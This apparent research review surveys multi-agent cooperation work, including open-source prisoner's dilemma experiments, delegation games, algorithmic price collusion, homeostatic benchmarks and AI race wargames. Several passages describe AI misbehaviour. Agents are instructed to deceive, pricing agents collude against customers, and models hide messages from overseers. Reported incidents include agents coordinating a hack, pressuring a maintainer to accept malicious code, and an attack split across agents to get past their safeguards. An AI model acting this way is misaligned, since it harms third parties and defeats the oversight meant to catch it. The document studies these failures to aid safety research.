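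In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models understand such programs. They asked models whether each of 239 published strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they also scrambled every other name. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

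An accuracy of 88% could be enough to make cooperating the better choice. Suppose a player's opponent predicts its move correctly with probability *q* and then copies the predicted move. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also use, cooperating earns 3*q* on average and defecting earns 5(1 − *q*) + *q*. Cooperating is better once *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 88% it earns 2.64, against 1.48 for defecting. However, the test was easier than real dealings would be, because nobody wrote those 239 strategies to mislead a reader.

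The second experiment allowed deception. In each of ten stages, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Before writing, each agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous stage. Some agents had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Over ten runs, the deceptive agents attempted the most exploitation and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. The same was true in a second, coin-collecting game. This is encouraging, though it shows only that one model was not good at deceiving other agents based on the same model.

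In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players publish their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code, and a language model interprets them. Models whose reasoning leads them to defect when they can't read an opponent's policy will cooperate conditionally when they can. If this holds more widely, a model's tendency to defect may depend as much on what it can see as on its character. But the game guarantees that the published strategy is the one played, whereas outside it an agent could publish one policy and follow another.

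### Loyal agents that still let their principals down

In practice most AI agents will act for somebody. At the Foresight Institute's workshop in July 2023, Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation spoke about delegation games, in which several people each hand a task to an AI agent and the agents then deal with one another. He separated control problems, where an agent doesn't serve the person it acts for well, from cooperation problems, where the agents don't work well together. He stressed cooperation because AI systems will meet each other more and more often. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023) summarizes the talk.

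*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024), the paper that followed, begins with an example of two driverless cars. The motorway is worth 6 to a car that has it to itself and 3 to each car if both take it. The coast road is worth 2 to a car that has it to itself and nothing if both take it. If a car takes the motorway when its passenger wants the sea view, control has failed. If both passengers want the motorway and both cars obey, they all sit in traffic, which is a cooperation failure despite perfect control.

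Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it, for a total of 6. Sending one along the coast would raise the total to 8, but this isn't Pareto-preferred, since that car's passenger drops from 3 to 2. It would be if the motorway passenger paid the other between 1 and 3. A payment of 2 would leave both with 4. Duettmann hopes AI assistants will find and carry out deals like this.

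The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when everyone follows their own interest. It is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. For the cars it is 8/6, or about 1.3. For the prisoner's dilemma in the payoff table it is 6/2, or 3. Two perfectly loyal agents playing that game for their principals would both defect, and each principal would get 1. Making the agents more loyal would not help, because each is already doing the best it can for its principal given what the other does.

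Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when principals perfectly control their agents, the loss can be almost as large as the payoffs allow. For example, suppose each player gets 99 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 100 and the other player gets 0. Loyal agents still defect, so their principals get 1 each instead of 99.

The paper measures control and cooperation with two scores each, all normally between 0 and 1. The last column shows the scores for two loyal agents that both defect in the payoff table, calculated with the version of the formulas used in the paper's experiments.

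| Measure | What it captures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | 1 |
| Individual capability | How much an agent achieves of what it could, given the others' moves | 1 |
| Collective alignment | How closely the agents' preferences match the welfare of the whole group | about 0.08 |
| Collective capability | How far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best total | 0 |

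A game of pure opposition would score 0 for collective alignment. The prisoner's dilemma comes close to pure opposition on this measure, even though both players would gain if their payoffs moved from 1 to 3. Collective capability measures how well agents cooperated but not how they did it, so transparent code, repeated dealings and side payments could all raise it.

In simulations of random games, the principals did better on average as any of the four scores rose. Capability was much harder to estimate from limited observations than alignment, which is a problem for anyone who wants to check how well agents will cooperate before releasing them.

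Even if agents score 1 on everything except collective alignment, their principals may miss the highest total payoff, because the agents may give one principal's wishes more weight than another's. Such scores guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse. "Gaming the Future" questions whether anyone can add up different people's gains, so by its standard this guarantee would be enough. The same doubt applies to the price of anarchy, which depends on such a sum. It doesn't apply to the basic problem in the prisoner's dilemma, because each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and only 1 from mutual defection.

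### When cooperation harms outsiders

High cooperation scores can also be a bad sign. Suppose two shops buy the same product for $10, and each has a pricing agent that can charge $13 or $15. A thousand customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

| Prices | Shop A's profit | Shop B's profit | Customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $13 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $13,000 |
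| A charges $13, B charges $15 | $3,000 | $0 | $13,000 |
| Both charge $15 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $15,000 |

For the shops this is a prisoner's dilemma, and ordinary competition keeps the price at $13. If both agents are FairBots and "cooperate" means charging $15, they will charge $15. Each shop gains $1,000, so both agents have served their principals perfectly, but the customers lose $2,000. The change is Pareto-preferred only if the customers are not counted.

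Something like this has probably happened with much simpler software. German petrol stations widely adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that margins over the wholesale price then rose by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. They read this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude. Language models could be harder to catch, since they can already hide messages to each other in innocent-looking text.

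At the 2023 workshop, a working group called "Preventing Collusion" proposed ways to make collusion harder. According to Duettmann and her co-editors, the group wanted to use simulations to find which features of a game encourage collusion, such as private channels and lasting identities. It suggested making the agents more varied, replacing them more often, and adding agents to supervise the others and keep them competing. It also warned that such measures could block cooperation that people want, and that tools for detecting collusion could be used for surveillance.

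Two examples illustrate the warning about blocked cooperation. Suppose each shop charges $15 until the other undercuts it, and $13 ever after. Undercutting earns $500 extra once and then costs $1,000 in every later round, so it pays only if the chance of each further round is below one in three. Replacing the agents often enough would therefore break up the cartel. But two AI developers with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can sustain safety testing in the same way only if that chance is at least one in two. With these numbers, increasing turnover would end the developers' cooperation before it ended the shops' collusion. Variety also has a drawback, as in the example of the two models with different driving rules.

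Neither turnover nor variety would stop FairBots from colluding, because they cooperate even if they meet only once and can cooperate with programs written quite differently from themselves. Hiding their code from each other would work, but it would also rule out the honest deals that make transparent agents attractive. The remaining option is to use supervisors, who must not join the collusion themselves. Research on countermeasures is young and has mostly dealt with narrow markets, where one study found that forcing sellers to change prices in larger steps can obstruct collusion. Researchers have also begun to audit groups of AI agents for collusion, for instance in *Colosseum* (2026).

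*Welcome New Players* raises a broader worry, that AI agents could "out-cooperate" people because they are better at making binding commitments. FairBot, for example, cooperates only with those whose cooperation it can prove, and nobody can prove that a person will cooperate. Two FairBots would get 3 each, while a person dealing with either would get at most 1. People could therefore be excluded from most of the good deals even if no AI is hostile. They could send transparent agents of their own, as Alice and Bob do, but they would then depend on being able to control those agents, and anyone without a good agent would still be excluded.

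## What the funded projects have produced

Programs such as FairBot pursue their goals without error, but real AI agents may not. One Foresight Institute grant supported a benchmark that tests whether agents can pursue several goals at once without overdoing any of them.

### Agents that know when they have enough

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, thinks AI agents need to understand goals based on homeostasis, the biological term for keeping quantities within a healthy range. A body, for example, needs some food but suffers from too much, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma always prefers a higher payoff. An agent that can have enough of something has less reason to take what others need. Pihlakas's approach would therefore weaken AI systems' motive to take resources, while "Gaming the Future" relies on barriers that stop them from doing so.

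*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents eight main test environments. An agent spends 400 steps on a small grid, gathering food, drink or coins. In some environments it loses points for having either too little food or too much. The Foresight Institute and the Long-Term Future Fund supported part of the work, and Joel Pyykkö co-wrote the early versions.

Pihlakas tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and several reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. For comparison, one agent moved at random and another followed hand-written rules meant to show roughly the best achievable score.

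| Environment | Random moves | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, where more is always better | 0.85 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food, with predators wandering about | −3.81 | −67.25 | 18.19 |
| Food, with penalties for too little and too much | −90.75 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink, with the same penalties for each | −181.76 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food that regrows more slowly when little is left | 9.04 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
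| One source of food for two agents | −87.45 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

GPT-4o mini did as well as the hand-written rules when more food was always better. When it had to stop at the right point, it did slightly worse than an agent moving at random. After about a million training steps, the reinforcement-learning algorithms also scored within two points of random on that test. Random moves did best where food regrows, because the agent took so long to find any that the food had time to spread. The hand-written rules ignored regrowth, so it is possible to score higher than they did there.

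Only the last environment has two agents that must take each other into account. Just one can eat at a time, and each earns points when it lets the other eat. GPT-4o mini scored 11.35, while the reinforcement-learning algorithms scored between −82 and −90 on the same changing maps. But the result comes from a single run, and this environment has no penalty for overeating, which may have helped. The points for letting the other agent eat also change the payoffs, much as a ruler's fine would, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. It tests whether agents can learn to take turns when somebody rewards them for it.

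*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), a follow-up with no outside funding, removed the map and gave language models only numbers to manage. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, each did ten trials of 100 steps on every task. Both could usually keep one quantity near its target, but they systematically failed with two, often after a good start. In one trial, GPT-4o mini began to raise its consumption of one resource by 5 units at almost every step, although it received feedback on its score after each one. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units in a single step and was nearly 11,000 above its target.

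In another task, the models could harvest up to ten units per step, divided between two resources, and each further unit of a resource was worth less than the last. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its harvest fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it took only the first resource. It finished with 1,076 units of the first resource and 154 of the second. If a stock's value grew with its square root, for example, one more unit of the second resource would by then have been worth about 2.6 times as much as one more of the first. An explicit hint to balance the two resources improved results considerably, but some trials still failed.

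Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy their own recent actions, or fall back on maximizing one thing when confused, but they did not test either explanation. They published examples of failures rather than overall scores, and the models are small and from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how often today's best models would fail. A more lasting lesson is that tests need to be long and repeated many times, because a short trial would have missed many of these failures and a few trials can miss rare ones. In the earlier experiments, Pihlakas sometimes saw a trained agent do very well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the rest. Ten trials of such an agent would reveal no failure about 60% of the time.

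David Bloomin received a grant for Metta, an open-source project that also uses gridworlds but studies how cooperation might emerge without a designer rewarding it directly. According to the Foresight Institute, the project examines how kinship and the choice of mates affect what agents learn. In biology, a gene for helping relatives can spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds what the helper loses. For siblings, the benefit must be more than twice the helper's loss. Copies of one AI agent are more closely related than siblings, so the same logic could make them very cooperative with each other, but it would give them no reason to cooperate with people.

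### A race to advanced AI, played 43 times

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about governments and companies racing to build advanced AI. The Foresight Institute's grant funded the game's web application, which the group Modeling Cooperation developed to make sessions easier to run. The game itself dates from 2018, five years before the grant programme, so its findings shouldn't be counted as results of the grant.

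*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws those findings from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In each game, one team plays the United States, one plays China, and two play technology companies. The teams are racing towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn covers two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep its choices secret afterwards. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice.

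Often more than one team reached this goal on the final turn, so the race ended in a multipolar world. The facilitator then rolled separately for the safety of each system, and one unsafe system was enough for a bad ending. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, a game with three systems would end well only 51% of the time, compared with 80% for a game with one. This result depends on the assumption that safe systems can't contain an unsafe one, while Duettmann's case for a multipolar world relies on AI systems keeping each other in check.

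The games give some support to her argument about first strikes. In quite a few, the side that was falling behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. The facilitators came to think that an agreement to respect the losers' autonomy was critical to a good outcome. In the earlier example, a nuclear-armed government valued war at 2 and rule by a rival at 0. If a treaty raised the value of losing the race to more than 2, the government would be better off waiting than going to war, even if the rival were certain to win.

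The loser would still have to trust the winner. Suppose losing is worth 5 if the winner honours the treaty and 0 if it doesn't. The government will then wait, however likely the rival is to win, only if it thinks the treaty has at least a 40% chance of being honoured. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think such trust would require technical safeguards inside the AI systems and mutual inspection of the most sensitive national-security technology, for which they see no precedent. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or build advanced AI together, at least one team usually broke the agreement. No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

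It is uncertain how well these results apply to real governments. At least 39 of the games included AI experts, but players have a reason to try to win and don't have to live with the consequences. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper, and they had written records of only 17 games. They report that in the games, China usually took safety at least as seriously as the United States. However, none of the 35 games with a stated location was in China, so this finding mainly concerns how people elsewhere imagine the Chinese government. The games are better evidence that well-informed people often fail to cooperate in a race, even when they know that failure could be disastrous.

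### Running the scenarios on a computer

The 43 games took four years to play, and the players, facilitators and dice rolls differed each time. If games with a treaty ended more peacefully, the treaty might have caused the peace, or cooperative players might have produced both. A computer model could run the same race thousands of times and change only the treaty.

Toby Pilditch of the Transformative Futures Institute, which Gruetzemacher directs, received a grant to build a computational model of AI scenarios with many actors. The Foresight Institute's 2024 workshop report calls it the first of its kind and says it will simulate how the actors respond to each other. Researchers could use it to examine the assumptions behind a scenario and try out policies. The report gives no results.

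A weakness of such a model is that a programmer has to specify how each actor makes decisions. If the programmer decides that a government attacks when its rival has an 80% chance of success, that rule will produce wars in the model, but nobody knows the true figure for a real government. The most useful output may therefore be a list of the assumptions that most affect the results, since researchers would then at least know what to investigate.

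At the same workshop, David Abecassis of Accenture and Vickram Premakumar of AE Studio proposed another approach, using language models as players, opponents and referees in wargames. These games would be faster to run than ones with human players, and would not require reducing a government's behaviour to a formula. But the models might reproduce familiar stories about war instead of predicting what governments would do. The pair also suggested that real rivals could play against each other, using cryptography to see the general outcome without revealing sensitive information.

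### From workshop ideas to grants

The report describes the language-model wargames only as a proposal, but two ideas from the 2023 workshop did reappear in funded work. According to Duettmann and colleagues, one working group considered using Markov blankets to define boundaries in a way that people could understand and machines could respect. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of something from the outside. For instance, someone who knows the state of a cell's membrane should learn nothing more about the cell's interior from the state of the surrounding fluid.

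Christopher Lakin, who attended that workshop, received a grant for the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop in Austin, Texas, in February 2024. The 13 researchers there produced a possible formal definition of "boundary protocols" and proposed modeling boundaries with Petri nets, diagrams of how a process moves from one state to another. They also planned a more mathematical workshop for that April.

A statistical definition could locate a boundary without showing who has the right to let others cross it. A guest and a burglar come through the same doorway, but only the guest has the owner's consent. "Gaming the Future" leaves who has that right largely to negotiation. The institute nevertheless returned to the idea of boundaries in its 2026 call. Pihlakas also plans an environment with buffer zones between groups of agents. For example, agents working in a forest must keep their fires from spreading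 into others' territory.

The other idea came from Keenan Pepper, who spoke about embedded agents at the 2023 workshop and later received a grant to study them in simple, safe environments. An embedded agent does its thinking inside the world it acts on. FairBot isn't embedded, because nothing that happens in the prisoner's dilemma can change its code. In the real world, an agent might alter its own program or its opponent's after each has read the other's code. The theorems about transparent agents assume that this can't happen. Pepper suggested games in which an agent succeeds by revealing its internal state to its opponents, which could help show how much of the theory holds without that assumption.

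The workshop reports describe most of the other proposals only as plans. In 2023 the participants' favourites, besides the project on collusion, were software that maps the arguments in a debate and personal AI assistants that protect their users' privacy. The 2024 proposals included "risk observatories" to watch for early signs of trouble, AI tools that find and fix flaws in open-source software, and a three-level system of international regulation. That system would require developers to use an international computing facility, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, for the riskiest models. Other countries could share in the benefits, but control over the most dangerous AI would be much more concentrated than the workshop's multipolar theme suggests.

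Some grants supported people and organisations instead of particular experiments. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, was to use its grant to add scholars and mentors working on cooperative and multipolar AI. The possible mentors included Andrew Critch and Jan Kulveit, who have made some of the strongest arguments that a multipolar world could fail without anyone seizing power. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, sought funding for several extra fellows in 2024. The Foresight Institute also lists the Cooperative AI Foundation as a grantee. The results of such grants are harder to trace, since a fellow's best work may come years later.

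### Helping agents and people to agree

The 2025 call asked for AI that helps people negotiate and mediate without manipulating them. One project on the institute's list of past grants studies threats to this goal by testing whether AI agents can collude through hidden messages and how they exploit the other party in a negotiation.

Pepijn Cobben and colleagues tried to improve cooperation among language models through mediation, contracts and structured communication. According to EuroSafeAI's *Research Line*, this recovered between 14% and 18% of the welfare that the models had lost by failing to cooperate. If lost welfare means the gap between the best possible total and what the agents achieve, two agents that defect in the payoff table lose 4, because they get 2 between them instead of 6. Recovering 18% of that loss would raise their total to about 2.7.

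That improvement is small compared with what the theory predicts. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 3 points would recover the full gains from cooperation, and so would a binding contract that both agents signed. The models may have failed to use the tools they had, or the tools may have been too weak to change the models' incentives. Either way, the experiment gives only limited support to Duettmann's hope that AI agents will find and enforce good deals by themselves. It also tested only agents dealing with other agents, so it doesn't show how well an AI would mediate between people.

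The institute has recently become more interested in larger groups of people, as shown by its Seoul workshop on democratic decision-making and its latest call. Some earlier speakers had already built tools for such groups. At the 2023 workshop, Colleen McKenzie of the AI Objectives Institute presented Talk to the City, which clusters people's opinions and lets others explore them through chatbots.

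In 2024, Divya Siddarth described how the Collective Intelligence Project worked with Anthropic to train a version of Claude on principles written by about a thousand randomly chosen people. Siddarth had found that such methods work well for gathering information that isn't available elsewhere. It is harder to establish whether they lead to better decisions, and Siddarth thinks this will take experiments with real people and institutions.

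### For and against simple models

Much of the research the institute has supported uses small, artificial worlds. Their main advantage is that they make failures easy to recognise. When GPT-4o mini eats too much on a grid of 25 squares, little else could explain the failure, and a few hand-written rules show that a much better score was possible. The tests are also cheap, which matters because most grants are small.

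Good results in a small world may not carry over to a large one. An agent that shares food when it earns points for sharing might not do so when it loses something by sharing. Bad results may not carry over either, because a model could handle a familiar task such as ordering supplies better than a long series of unexplained numbers. In GovSim, the test in which language models share fishing grounds or pasture, the agents talk between rounds, so they can persuade each other and make promises. The researchers still decide in advance what the agents can do.

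Real agents have found less predictable ways to cause harm. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation describes three cases in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In one, OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. In another, Anthropic agents worked together while pressuring the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. In the third, hackers divided an attack among several AI agents to get around the agents' safeguards. Anderson concludes that agents can often be safe individually but not as a group.

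Simple models are probably better for understanding known failures than for discovering new ones. A payoff table's players and moves are fixed from the start, so it probably would not have predicted the third case, where the hackers succeeded by changing who did what. Now that the problem is known, a researcher could study it with a simple model by dividing a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and measuring how much each agent needs to see before it refuses.

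Discovering new failures may require running large groups of capable agents in realistic conditions, which is expensive. The $10 million Fund for Multi-Agent Safety can pay for that more easily than the Foresight Institute, whose grants are typically $100,000 at most. The fund equals more than twenty years of the multipolar area's budget if the institute divides its current spending evenly among its research areas. Small grants can still pay for early prototypes and for ideas too speculative for a larger funder.
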